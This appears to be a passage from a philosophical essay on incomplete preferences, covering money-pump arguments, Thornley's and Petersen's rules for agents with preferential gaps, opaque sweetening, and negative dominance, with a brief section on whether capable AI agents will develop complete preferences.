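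A common worry about completeness is that nobody could form a view about every pair of options. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to mentally rank the options a certain way if one compared them. A calculator can similarly work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every answer. This answers the worry, but it doesn't help an owner who has compared the egg with the album at length and still has no ranking.

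### The trouble with precaution

Suppose the owner always keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative, and knows this about herself. Just once, on a whim, she trades the egg for the album. She is certain to keep the album afterwards, so she ends up with something she considers no worse than the egg. Gustafsson's argument still implies that the trade was irrational, because she could have gone on to trade the album for the egg less a dollar.

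He replies to this objection that none of his premises concerns what the agent believes it will do, so they should be no less plausible when the agent is certain about that. But if it's hard to believe that a swap is irrational when the agent knows it will end well, then at least one of the premises that imply it is irrational is doubtful.

Rabinowicz rejects the second premise, according to Gustafsson. In the earlier example, the first swap makes sense on the family weighing, which ranks the album above the egg, and the second makes sense on the market weighing, which ranks the egg less a dollar above the album. But making both swaps is worse on both weighings than making neither. So a sequence of choices could be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

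Gustafsson answers that we only make choices at particular moments, so a ban on a whole sequence of choices can't guide us if it doesn't ban any choice in the sequence. But she can follow the ban by deciding at the start to keep the album if she takes it, and remembering that decision when the second offer comes. If breaking that decision would be irrational, the third premise is false, because what she may do at the second offer then depends on more than the options still open. Gustafsson accepts that this would block his argument, so the dispute is over whether an agent may let its past choices guide it.

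### Never settling for less than one turned down

Thornley proposed a policy of this kind in 2023, under which an agent that has turned down an option X will not choose anything it disprefers to X. If the owner gives up the egg for the album, she will not then trade the album for the egg less a dollar, because that is worse than the egg she gave up. She may still make or refuse the first swap.

The policy also defeats the forcing pump. She won't take the egg less $2 after refusing the egg less $1, or the album less $1 after refusing the album. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end with either the egg or the album. The egg is better than the egg less $1, and the album is not worse. Once she can predict that she will follow the policy, Gustafsson's own rule of looking ahead with caution favours refusing the first offer.

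Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. His proof assumes that strict preference is transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its later choices.

1. The agent looked ahead before turning down A. So at least one of B and C is not worse than A, or it would have taken A.
2. Suppose the policy made it act against a preference. Then the policy would have to rule out one option, say B, because A ≻ B, and leave it with C although B ≻ C.
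3. By transitivity, A ≻ C. Now both B and C are worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

An agent following the policy therefore either chooses between options that its preferences leave open or acts on a preference it already has. Thornley says the proof extends easily to longer series.

In a longer series of choices, the agent has to consider the policy itself when predicting what it will do later. Suppose the owner can keep the egg. If she gives it up, she can take the album, and if she declines that too, she chooses between the egg less a dollar and the album less a dollar. The policy then rules out both remaining options, because she has already turned down something better than each. Looking only one step ahead might not prevent this, since she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. But if she foresees the problem, she can stop at the egg or the album. An agent can always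 find a suitable place to stop when the options are finite and strict preference is transitive, because at least one option isn't worse than any other.

### Whether the past may count

The policy makes two people with the same preferences and the same options behave differently. Someone who has just given up the egg is not allowed to choose the egg less a dollar over the album, while someone who never had the egg may choose either. Gustafsson considers the lost egg a sunk cost that should not influence the choice. He also points out that if the owner does make both swaps, she should regret the first, because only then did she give up something she prefers to what she ended with.

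But sunk costs usually lead people astray by making them act against their present preferences. Someone who sits through a dull film because she paid for the ticket would rather leave. Thornley's proof shows that the owner who keeps the album isn't giving up anything she would rather have. She uses her past only to choose between options when her preferences don't decide, as the customer at the ice cream counter used the alphabet, but doing so also protects her from a loss.

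The objection also has less force against someone who merely follows the policy than against someone who thinks it is rationally required. On Gustafsson's view, keeping the album is never irrational, so an owner who keeps it every time makes no mistake at the second offer, whatever her reason. Gustafsson can fault her only for taking the first swap, which raises again the case of the owner who knew all along that it would end well.

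Resolute choice means making a plan and sticking to it. In its strongest form, an agent sticks to its plan even when it would now prefer to do something else. The usual objection is that such an agent acts against its own preferences. An agent with gaps can avoid losses with a weaker form, which is much easier to defend. It follows its plan when it is indifferent between the options or has a gap between them, but it never overrides a preference.

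### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, for agents in general, including those who face uncertainty. At each point, the agent considers which whole plans it finds acceptable, and may follow any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of those plans. Like Thornley's policy, the rule uses the past only to choose among options that are already acceptable.

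Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. In the first pump, the owner who tosses coins is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

The theorems don't assume full transitivity. They require only that weak preferences never run in a circle with a strict preference somewhere in it. Given that condition:

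- Under certainty, preferences can't force even a short-sighted agent into a loss, as long as it eliminates any option it disprefers to another, along with any option tied with an eliminated one.
- An agent that picks its favourite plan at each point, without predicting whether it will stick to the plan, never ends with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. This extends to uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
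- An agent that works backwards from its predicted later choices gets the same protection, and here the result holds even if those chances do depend on its plans, as when somebody predicts its later choice and acts on the prediction.

The first result is consistent with Gustafsson's forcing pump, because his pump forces only an agent that obeys precaution, and the short-sighted agent doesn't look ahead. It refuses the egg less $1 because it prefers the egg it is holding.

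Petersen shows that an agent who works backwards using the simpler elimination rule, without the extra condition about earlier dominance, can still end up with a worse option than it could have had. This is because working backwards compares only the options at each point and can miss better ones elsewhere. Adding the condition fixes this.

So agents with gaps need not end up with worse outcomes. They can keep all their preferences and avoid every such loss, as long as they have a memory or make a plan at the start.

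### Acting as if the gaps had closed

Another objection is that even if the policy works, an agent that follows it may not keep its gaps. Every option the agent turns down rules out more options later, so its choices may come to look like those of an agent with complete preferences.

The owner's gap originally runs from the egg with a $400 bill to pay to the egg with $500 in cash. Suppose she gives up the egg for the album and follows Thornley's policy for the rest of her life. She will always choose the album over the egg with any bill attached. If somebody later offers her the egg with $300 and she refuses, she will also choose the album over the egg with $299. Her choice is then open only when the egg comes with between $300 and $500, so an observer would see a gap $200 wide, down from $900.

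Petersen calls this worry trammelling, after the word for hampering movement, and gives two replies. The first, written with Eric Chen, concerns agents that know the structure of the choices ahead, even if chance affects them. Such an agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start. Its later choices follow from that plan, so it may seem to have a preference when it is only carrying out the plan. In their example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could just as well have set off for the water.

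The second reply concerns agents that discover choices they had never considered. Petersen proves that if these choices involve no new options, the agent's preferences don't become more complete. If new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how complete the preferences can become, which depends on how many options the agent can't compare with one another. Some sets of options always remain open, however many choices the agent faces.

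The egg example illustrates the first case. If the only options that ever arise are the egg, the album and the egg minus a dollar, the policy rules out only the last, and only after the owner has given up the egg. She wouldn't have planned to end with that option anyway, and the policy doesn't restrict her choice between the egg and the album.

Both replies show that an agent can have gaps and still act consistently. They are less reassuring to someone who wants the agent's choices to keep varying over a long life. Once the mule is walking toward the hay, for example, it will keep going until it gets there, even though its preferences are still incomplete.

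### Committing to an exchange rate

Petersen was responding to the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argue that gaps make agents follow dominated strategies. They hold that an agent with gaps would benefit from committing itself to completing its preferences, and so would make that commitment if it could. The argument is strongest when the agent doesn't know which choices it will face.

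Suppose a coin toss decides which of two swaps the owner is offered. The invented numbers below show how each swap would change the value of what she has under each of her two weighings.

| Coin | Market weighing | Family weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +4 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +4 |

Either way, she will have a gap between accepting and refusing. If she always keeps what she has when she has a gap, she will refuse both swaps and gain nothing. But a plan to accept whichever swap comes up has an expected gain of 1.5 on both weighings, so before the coin lands she prefers that plan to refusing both swaps.

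Thornley's simple policy doesn't prevent this. If the coin lands heads and she refuses, she hasn't chosen anything worse than an option she turned down. Petersen's rule does prevent it, because it compares plans and not just final outcomes. The rules therefore protect her in different cases:

| Rule | Two swaps | Four offers | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | keeps the egg | pays a dollar | may refuse both swaps |
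| Keep what one has unless something is preferred | keeps the egg | keeps the egg | refuses both swaps |
| Thornley's policy | egg or album | egg or album | may refuse both swaps |
| Petersen's rule | egg or album | egg or album | plans to accept at least one |

When more swaps are possible, a good plan resembles a ranking. Suppose swap i comes up with probability pᵢ and changes the owner's position by mᵢ on the market weighing and fᵢ on the family weighing. She can also randomise. If no other plan is better on both weighings, her plan maximises λΣpᵢmᵢ + (1 − λ)Σpᵢfᵢ for some λ between 0 and 1, where the sums cover the swaps she accepts. She must therefore accept a swap when λmᵢ + (1 − λ)fᵢ is positive and refuse it when that sum is negative. The same λ applies to every swap, so it works as an exchange rate between the weighings.

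In the example with two swaps, accepting both fits any λ between 0.2 and 0.8. Accepting only the first fits a λ above 0.8, and accepting only the second fits a λ below 0.2. Refusing both fits no value of λ. If the coin were replaced by a device with thousands of possible swaps, a plan would usually fit only a narrow range of values of λ.

Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that an agent facing many uncertain trades has a reason to act on a consistent exchange rate, but the agent doesn't have to come to prefer that rate. The owner could adopt 0.4 or 0.6 without objecting to either, and her attitudes don't change when she picks one. She is like the customer who gave richness and freshness equal weight for convenience. If preference is defined as judgement, the owner still has her gaps. But once she has settled on a plan, someone who only wants to predict her choices can treat her preferences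 as complete.

### When a gap is a pattern of choice

The money pump in Gustafsson's book relies on defining preferences as dispositions to rank options mentally. His later paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* (2025), defines them by behaviour instead. Thornley cites both as sources of money pumps against agents with gaps. The change of definition matters because Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing stochastically between two options.

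Suppose the owner has gaps in this sense. She makes the first swap with probability p and, after making it, the second with probability q, so she loses a dollar with probability pq. If having a gap means choosing stochastically whenever the two options are available, p and q are both above zero, and so is pq. She can't follow Thornley's policy and keep the gap, because the policy would make q zero.

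Thornley can avoid this by letting the definition take history into account. After giving up the egg, the owner reliably keeps the album instead of taking the egg less a dollar. If she had never had the egg, she would choose between them stochastically. We could say that she still lacks a preference between them, since her choices vary with her history, or that giving up the egg has given her a preference for the album. On the second description, the policy does change her preferences, but only when she has given something up.

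To apply to an agent that follows the policy, a behavioural argument for completeness has to exclude the first description. It needs the premise that how an agent chooses between two options doesn't depend on what it has turned down. If an agent meets this condition, its gaps do lead to losses. But an agent following the policy doesn't meet it, and someone who thinks the policy is reasonable has no reason to accept the condition as a requirement of rationality. This is the dispute about sunk costs again, now in the form of a dispute about when two choices count as the same.

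### A requirement of reason and a forecast about machines

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires completeness. Some writers on AI have instead concluded from them that sufficiently capable artificial agents will have complete preferences, because such agents won't follow strategies that are worse according to their own preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't support either conclusion by itself, because it assumes completeness and isn't about losses.

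The first conclusion could be true and the second false. Even if it is irrational to let past choices count, a machine may let them count and avoid every loss. Thornley makes this point about resolute choice. He argues that what matters to an engineer is whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it obviously can. If we can train agents to do so, money pumps give them no reason to complete their preferences in advance.

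Likewise, the second conclusion could be true even if the first is false. Ordinary training can produce an agent with complete preferences in the behavioural sense, whether or not anyone has tried to exploit it, as the earlier discussion of deterministic policies showed. Thornley expects the agents he proposes to have complete preferences once deployed, even though they lack preferences between lives of different lengths.

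The forecast needs a kind of evidence that the philosophical argument doesn't. An agent that tosses a fresh coin at every gap does lose something, and training that rewards good results would tend to remove the habit. But the agent might instead acquire a complete ranking, learn to keep what it has, or learn to remember what it gave up, and no money pump shows which of these training would produce first. The argument from uncertain trades comes closer to supporting the forecast, since the agent would benefit from using one exchange rate across all such trades. Still, it supports a claim about the agent's plan more than one about its preferences.

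### Whether it helps to know what is coming

Perfect information here means knowing every choice in advance. This knowledge can only help an agent that follows Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule. In the first pump, an owner who has given up the egg can refuse the egg less a dollar even if she didn't foresee the offer. But she needs advance knowledge to avoid a loss when the options run out. If she gives up the egg and then the album, expecting something better, she may find only soured versions of each. Agents with complete preferences can suffer this kind of loss too.

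Knowing future offers can harm an agent that follows the rule of precaution. Suppose the owner doesn't look ahead in the series of four offers and tosses a coin at each gap. She refuses the first two offers because she prefers the egg she already has. At the third, she takes the album half the time. Otherwise she gets the fourth offer, and then she keeps the egg or takes the album less a dollar with equal chances. So there is only a one-in-four chance that she ends with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album she could have had. If she knows all four offers in advance and takes precautions, she pays the dollar every time. This loss comes from her distrust of her own later choices, and she could avoid it by deciding at the start to keep the egg.

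Knowing how the coin will land also weakens the case for an exchange rate. If the owner knows it will land heads and expects no other trades, she is choosing only between one swap and what she already has. She has a gap between the two, and refusing is no longer part of a worse plan. But if she knows she will be offered both swaps, one after the other, she again has a reason to accept both, even without uncertainty, because together they gain her 3 on each weighing. That reason comes from having several choices to make, and even a person who knew everything about her future would usually have several.

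## Gambles when a fully informed self would have no preference

An agent may prefer one gamble to another before a coin toss but have a preferential gap between them once it knows how the coin will land, even though it ranks the prizes the same way in both cases. An agent with gaps therefore has to decide whether to follow its current preferences or the ones it would have if it knew the result. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents this conflict through a puzzle about preferential gaps that remain when one option is slightly improved.

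### One dollar and two closed boxes

In a version of Hare's case, a dealer tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the Fabergé egg and which gets the wedding album. He closes the boxes and adds a dollar to one of them. The agent sees which box gets the dollar but not which prize is inside. As before, the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and adding a dollar to either doesn't create a preference.

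| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | egg | album |
| Dollar box | album and a dollar | egg and a dollar |

Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. Both boxes offer an even chance of the egg or the album, but only one also contains a dollar, so that box seems the obvious choice. Yet the agent knows that if it looked inside both, it would have no preference between their contents, whichever way the coin had landed.

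In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) think the agent must prefer the dollar box. They start with a choice between two money gambles. One pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but the first is better overall, because it offers an even chance of $4 or $2 instead of $3 or $1. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible prize, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some prize it is more likely to do so. The principle of stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer the dominating gamble.

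The dollar box stochastically dominates the plain one, and it is also better on the set-of-utilities model. With the earlier scores, the plain box has an expected utility of 8 on the market weighing and 6.5 on the family weighing, while the dollar box has 8.01 and 6.51. Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. Prospectism therefore rules out the plain box, because the dollar box has a higher expected utility on every such completion.

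Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue instead that the agent may take the plain box. Under their principle of Competitiveness, an agent may choose an option if its result is not worse than that of any alternative, however the world turns out. The plain box meets this condition.

### Deferring to an informed self

The argument from full information supports the plain box as follows:

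1. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that saw both prizes would not prefer the one in the dollar box.
2. So the agent can be certain now that, with full information, it would not prefer the dollar box.
3. An agent that is certain of this may lack the preference now.

The first two steps require only that looking inside the boxes wouldn't change how the agent ranks the prizes. The third step is the controversial one, though it seems reasonable because an informed self with the same tastes knows everything the agent knows and more.

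Francis and Gustafsson give a case where deferring to an informed self clearly fails. One gamble yields the egg and a dollar on heads and the egg alone on tails, and the other does the reverse. Once the coin has landed, the agent will certainly not be indifferent, because one gamble will have paid a dollar more. But the agent should be indifferent before the toss, since both gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes.

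They add a case in which an agent can stake $10 to win $1 on heads, make the same bet on tails, or not bet. The agent's fully informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting. The agent would still be foolish to bet, because it doesn't know which bet will win, and each loses $4.50 on average.

So anyone who relies on deference has to explain why we may defer to a lack of preference but not to a lack of indifference. Defenders of the plain box could answer that we may defer only when we know which of four relations will hold between the options for our informed self: a preference for one, a preference for the other, a tie or a gap. In the case of the boxes, the agent knows that its informed self would have a gap. In both counterexamples, the agent knows only that its informed self would have one of two opposite rankings, so it doesn't know which relation would hold between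 any two of the options. The rule therefore avoids both counterexamples and still permits the plain box.

But an agent has less reason to defer to its informed self's gap than to its informed self's preference. If the informed self would certainly prefer X, choosing X yields a better prize. If it would certainly have a gap, that may be because of a conflict the agent doesn't face yet. On heads, the informed self would have to give up the egg to get the dollar, and on tails, it would have to give up the album. Before the agent knows the result, both boxes offer the same chance of each, so it can take the dollar without reducing its chance of getting either one.

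If this is right, gaining information can create a preferential gap as well as remove one. The agent prefers the dollar box while the boxes are closed but has no preference once it sees inside. This gap would not be due to a lack of information, which is how the reader who objected to the example of the egg and the album explained apparent gaps.

### Whether only the final prize matters

Another defence of choosing the plain box is that we choose gambles for the sake of their prizes, and the agent is certain that the dollar box won't yield a prize it prefers to the one in the plain box. Schoenfield (2014) makes a similar argument about value, rather than preference, in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*.

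On one natural reading, this argument proves too much. Suppose we ignore every result on which the agent has no preference and let the remaining ones decide. Francis and Gustafsson then construct three gambles, shown here with a spinner that is equally likely to stop on each colour:

| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg and a dollar | album | egg |
| 2 | egg | egg and a dollar | album |
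| 3 | album | egg | egg and a dollar |

The agent prefers gamble 1's prize to gamble 2's on red and has a preferential gap between their prizes on green and blue, so it should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. For the same reason, it should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, so these preferences form a cycle.

Bales and colleagues find a rule of this kind plausible, but their case for the plain box relies only on Competitiveness, which doesn't produce the circle because it permits choices without requiring a preference. Giving up the stronger rule, however, would mean losing their explanation of why an agent should take the egg and a dollar for certain over a gamble that yields either the egg alone or the album.

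Francis and Gustafsson think we should look instead at what makes the prizes attractive. In their example, law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. One gamble makes someone a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other swaps the careers and adds a dollar to her salary either way. Both gambles give her the same chance of a fulfilling career, and the second pays a dollar more on average, so nothing she cares about favours the first overall.

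Bales and colleagues object to a similar argument by Hare on the grounds that we can't judge a prize by adding up its parts. In their example, someone has lost all her possessions in a fire, and a charity offers her one of two closed boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop, and the other a voucher for casual clothes. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if a coin it tossed landed heads, puts a suit in both boxes.

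| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | suit voucher, suit, dollar | casual voucher, dollar |
| Left | casual voucher, suit | suit voucher |

She would much rather have the casual voucher together with a suit than anything that includes the suit voucher, because she would then have clothes for both home and work. The boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so the dollar makes the right box better if we value the parts separately, but she should take the left one.

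This shows that a suit can be worth more with one voucher than with the other, but that doesn't count against stochastic dominance, which compares whole prizes. The left box stochastically dominates the right, because only the left can yield the combination she likes best and it does no worse in any other comparison. A dollar also differs from the suit, because it presumably adds about as much value to an egg as to an album.

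They also object to Hare's argument from a single closed box, which contains either the egg or the album and which the agent can take with or without a dollar. The agent should obviously take the dollar, and the chances are the same as with two boxes. Bales and colleagues reply that with one box, the agent should take the dollar whatever the odds, even if a die makes the album five times as likely as the egg. With two boxes, prospectism requires taking the dollar box only when the odds are balanced. On the earlier scores, the dollar box scores higher on both weighings only if its chance of containing the egg is between 49.875 and 50.1 per cent.

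The range is surprisingly narrow, but someone who favours the dollar box can explain why. When the odds are uneven, taking the dollar also changes the agent's chance of getting the egg, and the agent may not be able to say whether that change is worth a dollar.

### Swapping heads and tails

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the dollar box. Suppose a third box contains the album if the coin lands heads and the egg if it lands tails, with no dollar. The dollar box is a dollar better whichever way the coin lands, so the agent should prefer it to the third box. The third box differs from the plain one only in which prize goes with which side of the coin. If the agent is indifferent between those two, transitivity requires it to prefer the dollar box to the plain one.

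A defender of the plain box will deny that the agent has to be indifferent. Francis and Gustafsson derive the indifference from easier cases. Take a prize that is worse in every way than both the egg and the album, such as a broken cup. In a fair gamble between the egg and the cup, it shouldn't matter which prize goes with heads, and the same is true of the album and the cup. They also assume the sure-thing principle, which allows us to ignore any result on which two gambles yield the same prize. Now consider four gambles on the spinner:

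| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg | album | cup |
| 2 | cup | album | egg |
| 3 | album | cup | egg |
| 4 | album | egg | cup |

Each gamble comes from the one before by swapping the cup with one other prize, so the agent is indifferent between neighbouring gambles. By transitivity, it is indifferent between the first and the last. Both yield the cup on blue, so we can ignore blue. The agent must therefore be indifferent between a fair gamble that yields the egg on red and the album on green, and one that yields the album on red and the egg on green.

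A defender can keep the plain box permissible only by giving up transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or indifference to swaps between prizes that the agent can clearly rank. Giving up the last of these would mean caring whether a fair coin pays $10 on heads or on tails. The sure-thing principle is more tempting to give up, since some people already reject it because many people give special weight to certainty in ways that violate it, as the economist Maurice Allais described. *Hard Choices Made Harder* also treats opaque sweetening as a source of impossibility results showing that no decision theory can satisfy every plausible constraint.

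### Negative dominance and the independence axiom

Negative dominance, a weaker principle than Competitiveness, avoids the conflict with stochastic dominance. Under this principle, an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. This allows the agent to prefer the dollar box, because that box might contain the egg and a dollar, which the agent prefers to the egg alone, a possible prize of the plain box.

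But negative dominance conflicts with other standard principles. Lederman imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. Let (4, −2) mean gaining four apples and losing two oranges. She has a preferential gap between this trade and keeping what she has, written (0, 0), and another between (−2, 4) and (0, 0). Suppose she is offered a gamble with even odds of the two trades. On average she gains one apple and one orange, and she prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), so it seems she should prefer the gamble. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has, so negative dominance rules out preferring the gamble.

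The same numbers can show the conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose she is risk-neutral whenever she can rank all the possible results, so she values a gamble on apples alone, or on equal numbers of both fruits, at its average result. She rolls a die, with a one in three chance of gaining four apples and otherwise losing two. Then she rolls again for oranges on the same terms.

1. Each roll averages zero. By independence, adding a roll for oranges to each result of the roll for apples makes no difference to her. So she is indifferent between the two rolls together and keeping what she has.
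2. The rolls give different results four times in nine, and she then gets (4, −2) or (−2, 4) with equal chances, as in Lederman's gamble. In the other five cases, she gets (4, 4) once and (−2, −2) four times. These average (−0.8, −0.8), which is worse for her than (0, 0).
3. By independence, letting her keep what she has whenever the rolls match would be an improvement. So she prefers a four in nine chance of Lederman's gamble, and otherwise no change, to keeping what she has.
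4. By independence again, she prefers Lederman's gamble itself to keeping what she has.

Negative dominance forbids this preference. Lederman shows that the basic conflict remains when we relax the assumptions about risk, but it does depend on her having gaps about trades in both directions. It may not arise if, for example, she can't decide whether to give up oranges for apples but always knows whether to give up apples for oranges. Lederman thinks such one-sided gaps are implausible, since whatever makes one trade hard to assess should also affect the other.

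Lederman responds by giving up independence. He proves that a theory with negative dominance and a weaker form of independence is consistent, and the theory can also include stochastic dominance. It departs from the set-of-utilities model, in which independence always holds. Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes completeness, so it doesn't rule out Lederman's response.

### A job with an uncertain contract

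Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance instead. In their counterexample, someone starting a job can choose between a fixed package of $160,000 with 35 days' leave and a gamble with even odds of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. If she values both money and leave linearly, she would presumably prefer the fixed package, since the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days. She might prefer the fixed package to the gamble even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

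This can happen because her preferences depend on her exchange rate between money and leave. She would prefer the certain package to the one with 55 days if a day's leave were worth less than $3,000 to her, and to the one with 5 days if a day were worth more than about $1,333. If her rate is unsettled across the range from $1,000 to $4,000, she has a gap in both comparisons. But whatever rate she settled on, she would prefer the certain package to at least one of the others, and to the gamble as a whole.

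Francis and Gustafsson think negative dominance makes her care too much about whether she prefers one package overall, and too little about the money and leave that make her prefer it. A defender of negative dominance can reply that she will never receive the average package. This reply is weaker if she faces the choice many times. Suppose the gamble draws a new package every year for ten years. There is then about a 66 per cent chance that it will give her no more total pay and no more total leave than the certain package would, and less of at least one.

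Negative dominance would allow her to prefer the certain package for the ten years as a whole, but not for any single year. That is consistent, but I find it hard to see what she gains by withholding the preference each year. I think the counterexample succeeds for anyone who values money and leave linearly, because the certain package then offers more, on average, of everything they care about, without adding risk.

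### Two people and two careers

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use negative dominance to argue that value itself is complete. They suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable in value for the person who lives them. A coin toss then decides two people's careers.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first an artist, second a banker | first a banker, second an artist |
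| 2 | both artists, the first slightly better paid | both bankers |

1. If two outcomes differ only in whether one person is an artist or a banker, they are incomparable, because the two lives are. So two artists are incomparable with one artist and one banker, and so are two bankers.
2. Raising one artist's pay slightly doesn't change this.
3. So neither outcome of lottery 2 is better than either outcome of lottery 1. By negative dominance, lottery 2 is not better.
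4. But lottery 2 gives the first person better chances and the second person the same chances. So lottery 2 is better.

The last step relies on a Pareto principle called Personal Good. Roughly, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people stochastically dominant chances and everyone else equally good ones, without changing anyone's chance of existing. The two conclusions contradict each other, so we have to give up one of the principles, one of the smaller assumptions, or the claim that the lives are incomparable.

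Someone might object to the second step by arguing that the raise makes lottery 2's heads outcome better than one artist and one banker, since it is better for one person and worse for nobody. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that this reasoning produces a cycle. Let a be the artist's life, b the banker's, and a plus sign a raise. Then (a+, b) would be better than (a, a+), which would be better than (b+, a), which would be better than (b, b+), which would be better than (a+, b).

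They extend the argument beyond cases about careers to views on which existing is incomparable with never existing, and to many comparisons between whole populations.

### What a defender of incomparability can give up

Egalitarians already have a reason to reject Personal Good. They may prefer a lottery that leaves two people equally well off on either result to one that gives each of them slightly better chances but always leaves one far behind. The philosopher Ralf Bader, who discovered the puzzle independently, would also give up this principle. But it's hard to reject it on grounds of equality here, since lottery 2 gives both people the same career and almost the same pay. A better reason is that nobody benefits from a life she might have had but didn't. The drawback is that we would have to deny that lottery 2 is better, even though it improves one person's chances and leaves the other's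 unchanged.

Tarsney and colleagues think giving up negative dominance is the more natural choice for believers in incomparability. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if every admissible way of completing the rankings makes some outcome of the first better than some outcome of the second. The better-paid pair of artists beats a mixed pair if the artist's life ranks at least as high as the banker's, and the two bankers beat the mixed pair if the banker's life ranks higher. So lottery 2 can be better even though none of its outcomes is better on every ranking. The job example also satisfies the weaker principle, because every exchange rate makes the certain package better than at least one of the others.

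The replacement works especially well for those who think that incomparability is really indeterminacy between complete rankings. It does not help Schoenfield or Bales and colleagues, who compare gambles result by result. Their principles about gambles imply negative dominance, so they would have to give up those principles too.

The two principles also conflict in some cases with infinitely many outcomes, even if every comparison has an answer. In one of Tarsney and colleagues' examples, each possible person has a two in three chance of a good life, if she exists, yet there is always exactly one more bad life than good ones. A second lottery reverses the good and bad lives. Personal Good favours the first lottery, but negative dominance rules this out if we judge outcomes by their total welfare. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, which makes it easier to justify restricting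 one in the finite cases too.

### From value to preference

The argument is about value, and the revised version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, describes its targets as moral and prudential. Even if the argument succeeds, people could still have preferential gaps, like the earlier patient who has never ranked her two treatments. If she knew which was better and cared only about her own good, she would be irrational not to prefer it. But the argument shows only that a ranking exists, not what it is, and it doesn't apply to choices in which the agent cares about something other than value.

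We could apply it directly to one person's preferences by replacing the two people with two days and the two careers with the ice cream customer's flavours.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mint on Monday, pistachio on Tuesday | pistachio on Monday, mint on Tuesday |
| 2 | mint-chip on Monday, mint on Tuesday | pistachio on both days |

Gamble 2 gives her better chances on Monday and the same chances on Tuesday, if we consider each day separately. When we add the earlier scores over both days, either result of gamble 1 scores 16 for richness and 13 for freshness. Gamble 2 scores 13 and 17 on heads, and 20 and 10 on tails. So she prefers neither result of gamble 2 to either result of gamble 1, and by negative dominance she may not prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1. But gamble 2's average scores, 16.5 and 13.5, are higher than gamble 1's on both weighings.

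The customer may be able to avoid the conflict in a way that the example of the two careers doesn't allow. If she likes to vary her flavours, she has a reason to choose gamble 1 and to reject any principle that treats the days separately. If she doesn't care about variety, she has to give up either negative dominance or the day-by-day principle to keep her preferential gaps. Giving up negative dominance seems the smaller loss. She can then prefer gamble 2 before the coin lands and still have no preference between its result and the result gamble 1 would have given her.
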